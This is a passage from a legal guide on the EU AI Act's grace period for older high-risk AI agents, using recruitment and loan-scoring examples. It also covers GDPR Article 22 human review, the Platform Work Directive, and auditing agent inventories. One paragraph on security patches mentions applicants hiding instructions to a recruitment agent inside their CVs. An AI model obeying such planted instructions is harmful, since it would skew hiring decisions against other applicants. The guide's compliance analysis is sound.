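- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

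Section 2 includes the requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A change can therefore be substantial even if the agent still does the same job.

Recital 177 of the original Act, as reprinted by the European Commission, describes a significant change as "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. But the recital refers to changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", while Article 111(2) mentions only designs.

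Suppose the retailer starts using its recruitment agent to rank employees for promotion without altering the software. This changes the agent's purpose but arguably not its design. The wording of Article 111(2) favours keeping the exemption, especially as lawmakers rewrote that paragraph in 2026 and still mentioned only designs. On that reading, however, an employer could move an exempt agent from one sensitive task to another without losing the exemption, and the two terms would no longer be equivalent. It is safer for organisations to assume that a new purpose ends the grace period, although a court could decide otherwise.

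*Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment when a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires an actual effect. The article takes precedence, but a vendor has to test a change to find out whether it affects compliance.

### No conformity assessment to compare with

Whether a change is a substantial modification depends on comparing it with the system's initial conformity assessment. A recruitment agent released in 2025 never had this assessment because the Act did not yet require it, so both conditions in the definition are hard to apply.

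If the provider never did an assessment, it cannot have foreseen any change in one, so every later change meets the first condition. But if the agent never had a stop button, it never complied with Article 14, and a vendor could argue that no change meets the second condition because there was no compliance to affect. On that argument, the vendor could give the agent far more power and keep the exemption.

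Neither result makes sense. Because recital 177 calls the terms equivalent "in substance", a court would more likely compare the changed system with the version in use just before the cut-off date. It could then ask whether the change creates new risks, or makes the agent less accurate, less fair or harder to oversee.

The vendor therefore needs a record of the older version, such as the dated description and sample inputs that SRD Rechtsanwälte recommends. Test results would be particularly useful. If the vendor knows that the 2027 version wrongly rejected 4% of a fixed set of invented applicants, it can check whether the 2028 version does better or worse.

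### An unchanged design or no significant change

Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment contains another inconsistency. It allows companies to keep supplying units of an older system as long as its design "remains unchanged", but two sentences later it requires full compliance after a "significant change". These two tests conflict for minor changes, such as a corrected label on the agent's dashboard.

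The recital, read literally, could set a stricter rule for new customers. The vendor could correct the label for existing customers without losing the grace period, but the grace period would no longer cover sales of the corrected agent to new customers. Lawmakers might have wanted this, because letting companies sell more copies of an older product is already generous.

"Unchanged" more likely means "not significantly changed". Article 111(2) has only one threshold, and a stricter rule for new customers would discourage vendors from fixing faults. It would also work badly for hosted software, where old and new customers often use the same version. A vendor that plans to sell its agent after the cut-off should still record every change and explain why it considers each one minor.

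### Planned changes and systems that keep learning

If a system has had a conformity assessment, the provider can avoid a new one by planning changes in advance, because Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment from the definition of "substantial modification".

The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives a more specific rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

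For example, a vendor could document that its agent adjusts its scoring every week based on recruiters' corrections. The vendor could also set a maximum error rate of 5% on a fixed test and stop the learning if the agent exceeds it. A rise from 3% to 4% would then be within the plan, but a rise to 9% would not. The statement "the agent may improve over time" would probably be too vague, because it leaves out what will change and by how much.

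Many agents change because their vendors replace the language model or edit its instructions, not because they learn in this way. Those vendors would have to rely on the general exception for planned changes in Article 3(23). Schnurr suggests that a sufficiently broad initial assessment might cover even a new underlying model. Vendors therefore have a reason to assess a wide range of future versions at the start, but they would need evidence that those versions will still comply.

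Older systems cannot use these exceptions directly, because they have no initial assessment. If an older agent was already learning from recruiters' corrections before the cut-off, its vendor could argue that further learning is part of the original design. That argument is reasonable while the agent behaves much as before, but weak if the agent has learned to prefer different applicants.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

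Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. If the retailer's engineers rebuild the scoring in the agent it bought, the retailer must carry out the conformity assessment and meet the other provider duties. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the retailer keeps the modified agent for its own use.

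For an older system, the same change would probably end the grace period and make the retailer the provider. This would not affect the vendor's other customers, because Article 25(2) removes the vendor's role only for "that specific AI system". If the vendor makes the change for all its customers, the vendor remains the provider and Article 26 starts to apply to all of them.

The retailer may find it hard to take over an older agent. Article 25(2) requires the vendor to share technical documentation, but a vendor that never had to comply with the high-risk rules may not have written any. Before changing the agent, the retailer should find out what documents exist and agree with the vendor on which settings customers may change. A change within the range the vendor designed and tested is easier to defend as ordinary use.

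### How EU product law treats changes

Under Recital 128, the Act follows the established notion of substantial modification in EU product law. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to that law, sets out three criteria for when a modified product counts as new. As Schnurr summarises them, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk, and someone must supply the modified product or put it into service.

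The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. If the same approach applies to AI, a vendor that gives its agent a new email tool would have to test the tool and its effects, but might be able to reuse its existing tests of how the agent reads CVs.

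If a vendor adds a stop button to an older agent, the change affects compliance with Article 14, so it could end the grace period under a literal reading of Article 3(23). Under the *Blue Guide*'s higher-risk criterion, it would not, because the button reduces risk. A court would probably prefer the *Blue Guide*'s result, because the literal reading would give vendors a reason not to add stop buttons to older agents.

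Medical device law offers a more detailed model. Schnurr describes guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group that gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart for distinguishing them. The guidance covers a transitional rule for devices certified under older EU directives, so it addresses a question similar to the one in Article 111(2). But those devices had certificates to use as a baseline for judging changes, and older recruitment agents don't.

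The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. According to Schnurr, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on it is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a vendor's summary of the draft, reports that a documented risk assessment should help manufacturers of older products show that later updates are not substantial modifications. An AI vendor could also document a risk assessment before December 2027, although no rule guarantees that an authority would accept it.

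### Guidelines on substantial modification

The Commission has not yet provided similar help for the AI Act. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to develop guidelines on substantial modification, and its list of planned guidelines, reprinted in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes them.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published either these guidelines or those on Article 25. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, tells companies with older systems that guidance on substantial modification will follow.

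Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list which changes count and which do not, and that they normally exclude routine updates. Too broad a definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. Applicants, however, have an interest in a broader definition because it would bring more older systems under the Act's protections.

### Seven common changes to an agent

The table gives a judgement on seven changes made to an older recruitment agent on or after 2 December 2027. No court has ruled on any of them.

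| Change | Does it end the grace period? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No | High |
| New version of the underlying model, chosen by the vendor | Probably, if it clearly changes which applicants the agent rejects | Low |
| Rewritten system prompt | Only if it changes the agent's criteria or tasks | Medium |
| New tool that lets the agent act as well as advise | Probably, if the agent can act without approval | Fairly high |
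| Fine-tuning on company data | Probably, if the data are new to the agent and change its results | Medium |
| Removal of a human approval step | Probably, if the vendor removes it from the product; unclear if only the employer's procedure changes | Medium for the product, low for the procedure |
| Extension to a new group of people | Probably not for similar jobs; probably for a different listed use | Low |

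### Security patches and new models

Suppose the vendor fixes a fault that let applicants hide instructions to the agent in their CVs. The patch affects cybersecurity, a Section 2 requirement, so a literal reader could call it a substantial modification. But it reduces a risk and leaves the agent's task unchanged, and product law would normally treat it as maintenance. The vendor should release the patch separately from new features, because a larger update that includes it might still be a significant change.

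A new underlying model is much harder to judge. The interface and purpose stay the same, and vendors replace models often enough to call it routine. But the model does the ranking, so a new one may reject different people and respond differently to the same instructions. Schnurr leaves open whether a vendor makes a substantial modification when it changes the model in a hiring tool and significantly affects the tool's accuracy.

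A new model can change many individual decisions while barely changing the overall rejection rate. Suppose the old model rejects 300 of 1,000 invented applicants and the new one rejects 310. The new model may have accepted 25 people whom the old one rejected and rejected 35 whom the old one accepted, which changes the decision for 60 applicants. The vendor should check who those applicants are and whether the new decisions are better, and run each model several times to allow for random variation.

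Vendors cannot always avoid this problem by keeping the old model, because the AI laboratory that supplies it may withdraw it. Testing the replacement on real applicants can also be risky. Schnurr points out that when a provider sends some users to an updated version of a system already on the market, this may count as deploying the modified system. The vendor should therefore test first on invented or past applications.

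### New prompts, tools and training data

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a language model receives before it starts a task. Editing the prompt may be a significant change if it alters the criteria an agent uses to judge people, even though the edit requires no new code and a vendor could reasonably call it a change of settings. Telling the agent to write more politely would hardly matter, but telling it to treat career breaks as a lack of motivation would probably be a significant change, because it could disadvantage parents who took time off to care for children.

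Changing settings outside the prompt raises the same issue. In another of Schnurr's examples, a human resources department uses the vendor's interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the score needed to make the shortlist. Schnurr notes that this may change the risks even though nobody has altered the code or training data. The employer has a better argument that the design is unchanged if the vendor offered those settings before the cut-off date and tested the range of values the employer chose.

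New tools are easier to judge because they change what the agent can do. Suppose the agent used to recommend rejections and the vendor now lets it email applicants directly. Applicants now receive rejections before anyone has seen them, so a recruiter can no longer ignore a bad recommendation, even if the agent still makes the same assessment. Schnurr gives tools that let a system operate more autonomously as an example of a change that can affect compliance.

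If a recruiter must still approve every email, the argument that the change is significant is weaker. Adding a tool that only looks up a shop's opening hours would probably not count as a significant change.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. If the retailer fine-tunes the agent on ten years of its own hiring decisions, the agent may learn the preferences of past managers, including discriminatory ones. This would affect data quality and accuracy, so it would probably end the grace period and make the retailer the provider. The retailer could argue that the agent still ranks applicants for the same jobs, and its case would be stronger if tests showed little change in the results.

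Regular retraining on the same kind of data is closer to maintenance. Schnurr gives the example of a department that retrains its hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly change how well the tool performs for different groups. Whether that change is significant would depend on its size and the groups it affects.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the original computing power for deciding when fine-tuning creates a new general-purpose model. This is a separate test that concerns the duties of model providers, so the retailer could use far less computing power and still substantially modify its recruitment agent.

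### Fewer approvals and more applicants

Suppose a recruiter has to confirm every rejection, and the vendor then releases a version that sends rejections automatically. The new version probably ends the grace period unless other safeguards keep the risk at the same level. It directly affects human oversight, and Schnurr includes changes to oversight arrangements among those that may alter a system's risks. The vendor could argue that Article 14 does not require approval of every decision and that recruiters can still reverse a rejection afterwards, but the agent has still become more autonomous.

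The outcome is less clear if the software always offered both modes and the retailer switches from one to the other. The risk to applicants increases in the same way, but the retailer has not changed the design, so it could end its checks without triggering the Act's duty to appoint overseers. An authority might object that the switch affects compliance in substance, so the retailer should get legal advice before relying on this reading.

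Extending an agent to more people also leaves the software unchanged. If the retailer opens a new shop and uses the agent for the same sales jobs, the grace period should continue. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company buys a tool that the vendor assessed for entry-level retail jobs, then uses it for all its vacancies. Both uses are recruitment, but the tool may be much less accurate for accountants than for sales assistants. Schnurr considers this kind of expansion, within one listed use, ambiguous.

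Moving an agent from job applicants to existing employees is a bigger change, because Annex III lists recruitment and the management of workers as separate uses. Schnurr assumes that a shift from one listed use to another is substantial. For an older system, the employer could still argue that a new purpose alone is not a change in the system's "designs" under Article 111(2). That argument would be weaker if the employer also connected the agent to attendance records or performance reviews, because that would change the agent's data as well as its purpose.

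### Many small updates

An agent can change considerably through updates that are each too small to matter. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants with foreign diplomas at the cut-off date, and each of the next eight updates raises that rate by one percentage point. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one will find eight small changes, even though the error rate has tripled to 12% since the cut-off date.

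Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks on whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise companies' costs. The Act does not explicitly require such checks for older systems, but a vendor that relies on the grace period should still compare every new version with the one from the cut-off date, and the retailer should ask for the results. If the vendor has replaced that version without keeping test results, neither company will have much evidence that the design is essentially unchanged.

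## Human review required by other EU laws

The grace period in Article 111(2) suspends only duties under the AI Act. Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law unaffected, so an agent exempt from Articles 14 and 26 may still need a human reviewer. That duty comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. People who find work through apps and websites, such as couriers and drivers, have further rights under the Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831.

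### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, reprinted in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Article 22 therefore applies if the retailer's agent rejects applicants and emails them before a recruiter has looked at their cases.

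A "right not to be subject" to something could mean that people have to object first. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's article, explains, the Court treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. An organisation therefore needs an exception before it starts making such decisions. There are three:

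- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

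None of the exceptions fits recruitment well. Applicants can hardly refuse consent if they think refusing will cost them the job. To rely on the contract exception, the retailer would have to show that automation is necessary and not just convenient, which is harder for a shop with 30 applicants than for a chain with 20,000. Many employers will find it safer to have a recruiter make the decision.

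Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter genuinely decides before the rejection goes out. If a recruiter only reconsiders a rejection when the applicant asks, the original decision is still automated and the retailer needs an exception. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which exceeds the AI Act's limit for deployers.

### When a score is the decision

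The leading case on what counts as an automated decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it merely supplied scores and lenders made the decisions.

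Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. The referring German court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court held that, in those circumstances, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

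The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain an automated decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

A credit agency in this position needs an exception of its own. It usually has no contract with the loan applicant, so it has to rely on explicit consent or on a law that authorises the scoring. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's statute on scoring qualifies as such a law, but expressed serious doubts.

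Under the judgment, Article 22 might also cover the scores that a vendor gives job applicants on its own servers and sends to employers, if the employers follow them almost automatically. Whether the vendor is a controller would depend on who decides how it uses the data. If the retailer runs the agent itself, the same reasoning suggests that a recruiter's click does not make a rejection a human decision when the score determines the outcome.

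The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". The retailer would be in a better position if it could show that its recruiters read the applications and have rejected some of the agent's advice for good reasons.

### Explaining an automated decision

A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerns the explanation people can demand. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

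MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly income had been €200 higher.

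If the controller believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A bank therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision just by citing its vendor's confidentiality clause.

If an agent is built on a language model, it is safer to base such an explanation on a rerun of the case with one detail changed than on the model's own account of its reasoning.

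The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidelines distinguish between general and specific explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. A general explanation describes the decision-making process and the categories of data that may affect the decision. A rejected applicant will usually also need a specific explanation, because a general one does not identify which fact counted against them. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a similar right to an explanation for some decisions that people make using an AI system's output.

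### What makes human intervention meaningful

The GDPR does not define human intervention. Under the consultation draft of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a decision made without meaningful human intervention is based solely on automated processing. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

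The data used by a bank's scoring agent may not show, for instance, that an applicant's income fell last year because of parental leave. A loan officer who sees only the score and that data cannot take the leave into account. The officer needs a way to ask the applicant and enough time to do so.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises EU institutions, examines why reviews fail in practice. The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the power to override the system and intentions that fit the role. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but its examples show how an organisation can have reviewers and still lack meaningful review.

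Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes.

The fourth condition mattered in Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. The staff already had the power and knowledge to stop wrong notices, so better training would not have helped much while the targets stayed in place.

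Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone. This goes further than the SCHUFA judgment, which concerned scores that largely determined the outcome, but it is a sensible precaution. An organisation that wrongly assumes its staff make the decisions will have no exception under Article 22 and no procedure for objections.

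The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these ideas into practical questions for EU institutions. Among other things, it asks whether:

- reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review;
- they can halt the whole system without risking reprisals;
- more than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects;
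- the organisation records and analyses every override;
- it regularly tests reviewers with planted errors, and also tests how they decide without the system;
- it reassesses the oversight procedure whenever it updates the system.

The EDPS did not design the checklist as a compliance test, and private companies do not have to follow it. But a company that answers "no" to most of these questions would struggle to persuade an authority that its staff really make the decisions.

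PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch draft suggests counting overrides and planting errors to test reviewers. Frequent overrides can be a sign of a faulty system, and the EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly should not be in use.

### The proposal to change Article 22

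As of 6 December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed a change in November 2025, in the data part of its Digital Omnibus. That proposal is separate from the AI amendment that took effect in July.

The Commission wants to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a rule that permits them on three legal grounds. The new rule would keep the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. SPCR's *Stop the Council Compromise on Digital Omnibus!* (2026), a joint statement by eleven business federations, supports the change as a clearer fit with modern services.

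The three grounds largely match today's exceptions, but the Commission would also allow the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Lenders and employers would no longer have to show that human assessment was impractical. Applicants would keep the right to a review afterwards but would more often receive an automated decision first.

Member states were less enthusiastic. EDRi, a digital rights group, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, and welcomed this. When the business federations responded to the Council text of 18 June, they were still asking for the Commission's approach.

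The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can begin once Parliament has one too, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that every line could still change before then. The existing rules remain fully in force until the EU adopts a new text, as NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes for the whole data package. It is therefore too early for organisations to redesign their review procedures around the proposal.

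### Human oversight of platform work

*Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the Platform Work Directive alongside the GDPR and the AI Act as EU laws that mandate human oversight. The directive applies to digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise work that people do for customers. It protects both employees and self-employed people, and covers systems that make or support significant decisions.

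Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee their automated systems and to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect the people who work through the platforms. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that may include changing the system or ending its use.

Platforms must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these staff from dismissal and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires overseers to have authority but doesn't protect them in this way, so a recruiter who stops the retailer's agent has less explicit protection than a platform employee who overrides a decision.

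Under the directive, only a person may restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or take any other decision that harms them to a similar degree. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI describe a tutoring platform whose system closes the accounts of tutors with low scores. The platform would have to let a member of staff decide whether to close an account.

Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and a contact person to discuss it with. The platform must give written reasons for suspensions, terminations and refusals to pay by the day the decision takes effect. If the tutor asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. A platform that has infringed the tutor's rights must correct the decision or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

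Member states had to put these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. A directive does not normally bind private companies directly, so tutors in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce it against a platform. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies in any case. Platforms that operate in several countries need to check the law in each.

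### How the laws differ

The table compares the two laws with the AI Act's oversight duties.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A platform's use of automated systems to monitor people or to make or support significant decisions about their work | Use of a high-risk AI system |
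| Who must act | The controller | The digital labour platform | The provider, for the design; the deployer, for the overseers |
| When a person acts | Before the decision, to keep it outside Article 22; otherwise on request afterwards | At the decision itself for suspensions and terminations; in regular evaluations; on request afterwards | While the system is in use, with no general requirement to approve each output |
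| Older systems | No exemption | No exemption, once national law applies | Exempt until the design changes significantly, with a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

The GDPR and the directive also apply to software that is not AI. A spreadsheet formula that automatically refuses loans can breach Article 22, although the AI Act would not cover it. Conversely, the AI Act can require oversight of a high-risk system even if a person makes every decision.

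### A loan-scoring agent in use since 2025

Consider a private bank that built its own agent and has used it since March 2025. The agent reads consumer loan applications, analyses the applicants' bank statements and calculates a score. It automatically refuses everyone who scores below a threshold, 120 people a day.

Annex III lists creditworthiness assessment, but because the bank's agent entered service before December 2027, the AI Act will not require the bank to appoint overseers unless the agent's design changes significantly. However, Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to every refusal.

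The bank could rely on the contract exception, but an authority might object that loan officers can assess applications too. Explicit consent is safer if applicants have a real choice, for example between an automated answer within minutes and a loan officer's decision within three days. The bank must tell applicants about the automated decision and review a refusal if they ask. If 10% of refused applicants request a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the bank needs three hours of work a day.

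Alternatively, a loan officer could decide on every refusal before it goes out. At 15 minutes each, 120 refusals a day would take 30 hours, or four full-time officers. If one officer confirmed all 120 in two hours, they would have one minute for each. An officer with time only to look at the score would probably not be making their own decision, so Article 22 would still apply despite the review.

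An applicant may still have a right to a review even if a loan officer genuinely made the decision. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, consumers can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The Platform Work Directive is not relevant because the applicants do not work through the bank.

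If the bank bought the score from a credit agency and almost always followed it, the agency would be making an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment and would need its own exception.

If the bank significantly changes the agent's design in 2028, the AI Act's duties will apply in addition to the existing ones. The loan officers who review refusals could then also serve as overseers under Article 26, but the bank would have to give them a way to stop the agent, and someone would have to monitor approvals as well as refusals.

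## How to audit a portfolio of AI agents

An audit starts with a list of the AI agents the organisation uses. For each entry, the compliance team decides whether the oversight duties apply, from what date, and what is missing. The AI Act does not require deployers to keep such a list, but without one an organisation can't tell which systems need overseers and will struggle to show that an older system is exempt.

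Each row of the list should cover one deployment. An office assistant that drafts emails, summarises CVs and rates employees needs three rows, because each purpose affects different people and may fall into a different risk class. The European Commission similarly says in its draft guidelines that if a credit-scoring system also has other purposes, the compliance assessment should cover only the high-risk one. Rows that share a product should also share a reference number, because one vendor update can change all of those deployments.

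### How complete inventories are

The best recent evidence comes from Dutch public bodies, and there seem to be no comparable figures for companies. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations reported they were using or had used. The organisations had published only 5% of these systems in the national Algorithm Register. For more than half, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

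The organisations could name the systems when asked, and 167 were still experimental, so the 5% figure does not mean that they had lost track of the rest. But the count relied on their own answers, so it left out any system they had forgotten or never knew about. The Dutch cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025).

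Of these organisations, 88% used no more than three systems. A company whose employees can each set up an agent in an afternoon probably has a harder job.

Classification is uncertain too. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* classified the riskiest use of each of 628 German AI start-ups, but could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. Depending on the 69 unclear cases, between 23% and 34% of the 628 start-ups are high-risk.

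An earlier appliedAI study of 106 systems, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), left the risk classification of 40% unclear. The two results are hard to compare because the earlier researchers had only drafts of the Act. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the 2023 study also left out the Article 6(3) filter and covered mainly industrial systems.

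An ordinary employer will probably find that fewer than a quarter of its deployments are high-risk, since the newer study counted only each start-up's riskiest use. But it should expect to find some deployments it cannot classify, so the inventory needs a field for uncertain classifications.

### Finding unregistered agents

A compliance team can search three main sources, each with its own gaps:

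- **Purchasing records** show subscriptions, including small ones that employees claim as expenses. They miss free tools, and agents that a vendor has added to a product the company already had.
- **Identity and access logs** show which programs can read mailboxes, calendars and databases. They can reveal home-made agents, but not what people use them for.
- **Staff surveys** can reveal purposes. Asking "Does any software score, rank or summarise people for you?" will probably find more than asking "Do you use AI?", and employees will answer more honestly if the employer promises not to punish them for using unapproved tools.

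The team can also use the logs to check who has accessed each agent and its data. The Dutch report *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that six of nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Searching logs can amount to staff monitoring, so the team should first check employment and data protection law.

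Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many agents the audit has missed. Suppose the team finds 40 agents in purchasing records and 30 in access logs, with 20 in both. The logs contain half of the 40 purchased agents. If they also contain half of all agents, the company has about 60. The team has found 50, so about ten are missing. The true total is probably higher, because agents that the IT department bought and set up are likely to appear in both sources, while unofficial ones may appear in neither.

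The EU database of high-risk systems cannot replace this search. It focuses on what providers supply, whereas an organisation's own register shows what it uses, as the Dutch data protection authority points out in Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. That register can also include important non-AI algorithms, which matters because the GDPR covers them.

### What to record

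For each deployment, the team should record:

- **Purpose:** the task or decision, in enough detail to classify it, such as "flags forged income statements in loan applications".
- **People affected:** who they are and roughly how many the agent deals with each month.
- **Role and vendor:** who developed the agent, whose name it carries, and what the vendor's terms and sales pages said at the time of purchase.
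- **Dates:** when the first unit of that type and model went on the EU market or into service there and, separately, when the organisation first used it.
- **Version history:** every change to the model, instructions, criteria and settings, with its date and who made it.
- **Tools and permissions:** what the agent can read, change, send, delete or pay for, and which of these actions need approval.
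- **Linked systems:** what supplies the agent with information and what uses its output.
- **Present oversight:** who oversees the agent, how much time they have, what they can override and how they stop it.
- **Evidence and doubt:** the document behind each answer, and how certain the answer is.

The IT department will know an agent's permissions, but it may not know that shop managers follow the agent's scores without reading the applications. Someone from the department that uses the agent should therefore confirm each row.

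### The tests in order

The tests below apply the rules from the earlier sections. The law does not prescribe an order for the tests, but running them in a different order can give wrong answers.

| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it an AI system, and does the organisation use it or its output in the EU? | Test 2 | Outside the Act; test 10 |
| 2 | Does it involve a banned practice? | Stop using it | Test 3 |
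| 3 | Does it serve a use listed in Annex III, or meet the conditions for AI in regulated products? | Note which, then test 4 | Test 4 |
| 4 | Is it part of a combined system that serves a listed use? | High-risk; test 6 | Listed use: test 5. Regulated product: high-risk, test 6. Neither: not high-risk, test 10 |
| 5 | Does it meet a condition of the Article 6(3) filter without profiling anyone? | Not high-risk; get the provider's written assessment, then test 10 | High-risk; test 6 |
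| 6 | Did the organisation develop it, put its own name on it, substantially modify it or give it a high-risk purpose? | Probably the provider, and usually also the deployer; test 7 | Deployer; test 7 |
| 7 | Was the first unit of this type and model on the EU market or in service before the cut-off date? | Test 8 | Duties apply from first use; test 10 |
| 8 | Has its design changed significantly on or after the cut-off date? | Duties apply from the first use of the changed version; test 10 | Test 9 |
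| 9 | Is it intended for public authorities? | Duties apply by 2 August 2030; test 10 | No oversight duties under the Act for now; test 10 |
| 10 | Do other rules apply, such as the Act's transparency duties or the GDPR? | Add them to the row | Finish the row |

The audit checks for banned practices early because the bans already apply, with no grace period, and there is no point in working out how to oversee a practice that is banned.

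A "no" in test 3 still leads to test 4, because an agent with a harmless task can be part of a high-risk system. The filter has to come after test 4 because it doesn't apply to a component that helps to influence a high-risk decision. Checking for profiling first in test 5 saves time, because if the agent profiles people, its provider doesn't need to consider the filter's four conditions.

The auditor establishes the organisation's role before checking the dates because a company that gives a tool a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, which probably has its own first date. The auditor then checks for design changes before turning to the question about public authorities, because a significant change makes the duties apply earlier than 2030.

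Every deployment still in use needs test 10. The GDPR already applies, so the team should run that test without waiting to settle a difficult question about dates. If an answer is unknown, the safest course is to assume the duties apply and note which document would settle it.

### A worked portfolio

Suppose a group of companies runs shops, lends money to consumers, processes benefit applications for a municipality and owns a private hospital. It audits ten deployments in March 2028. The table assumes that the law has not changed since December 2026. It leaves out the duty to support AI literacy, which applies to every row.

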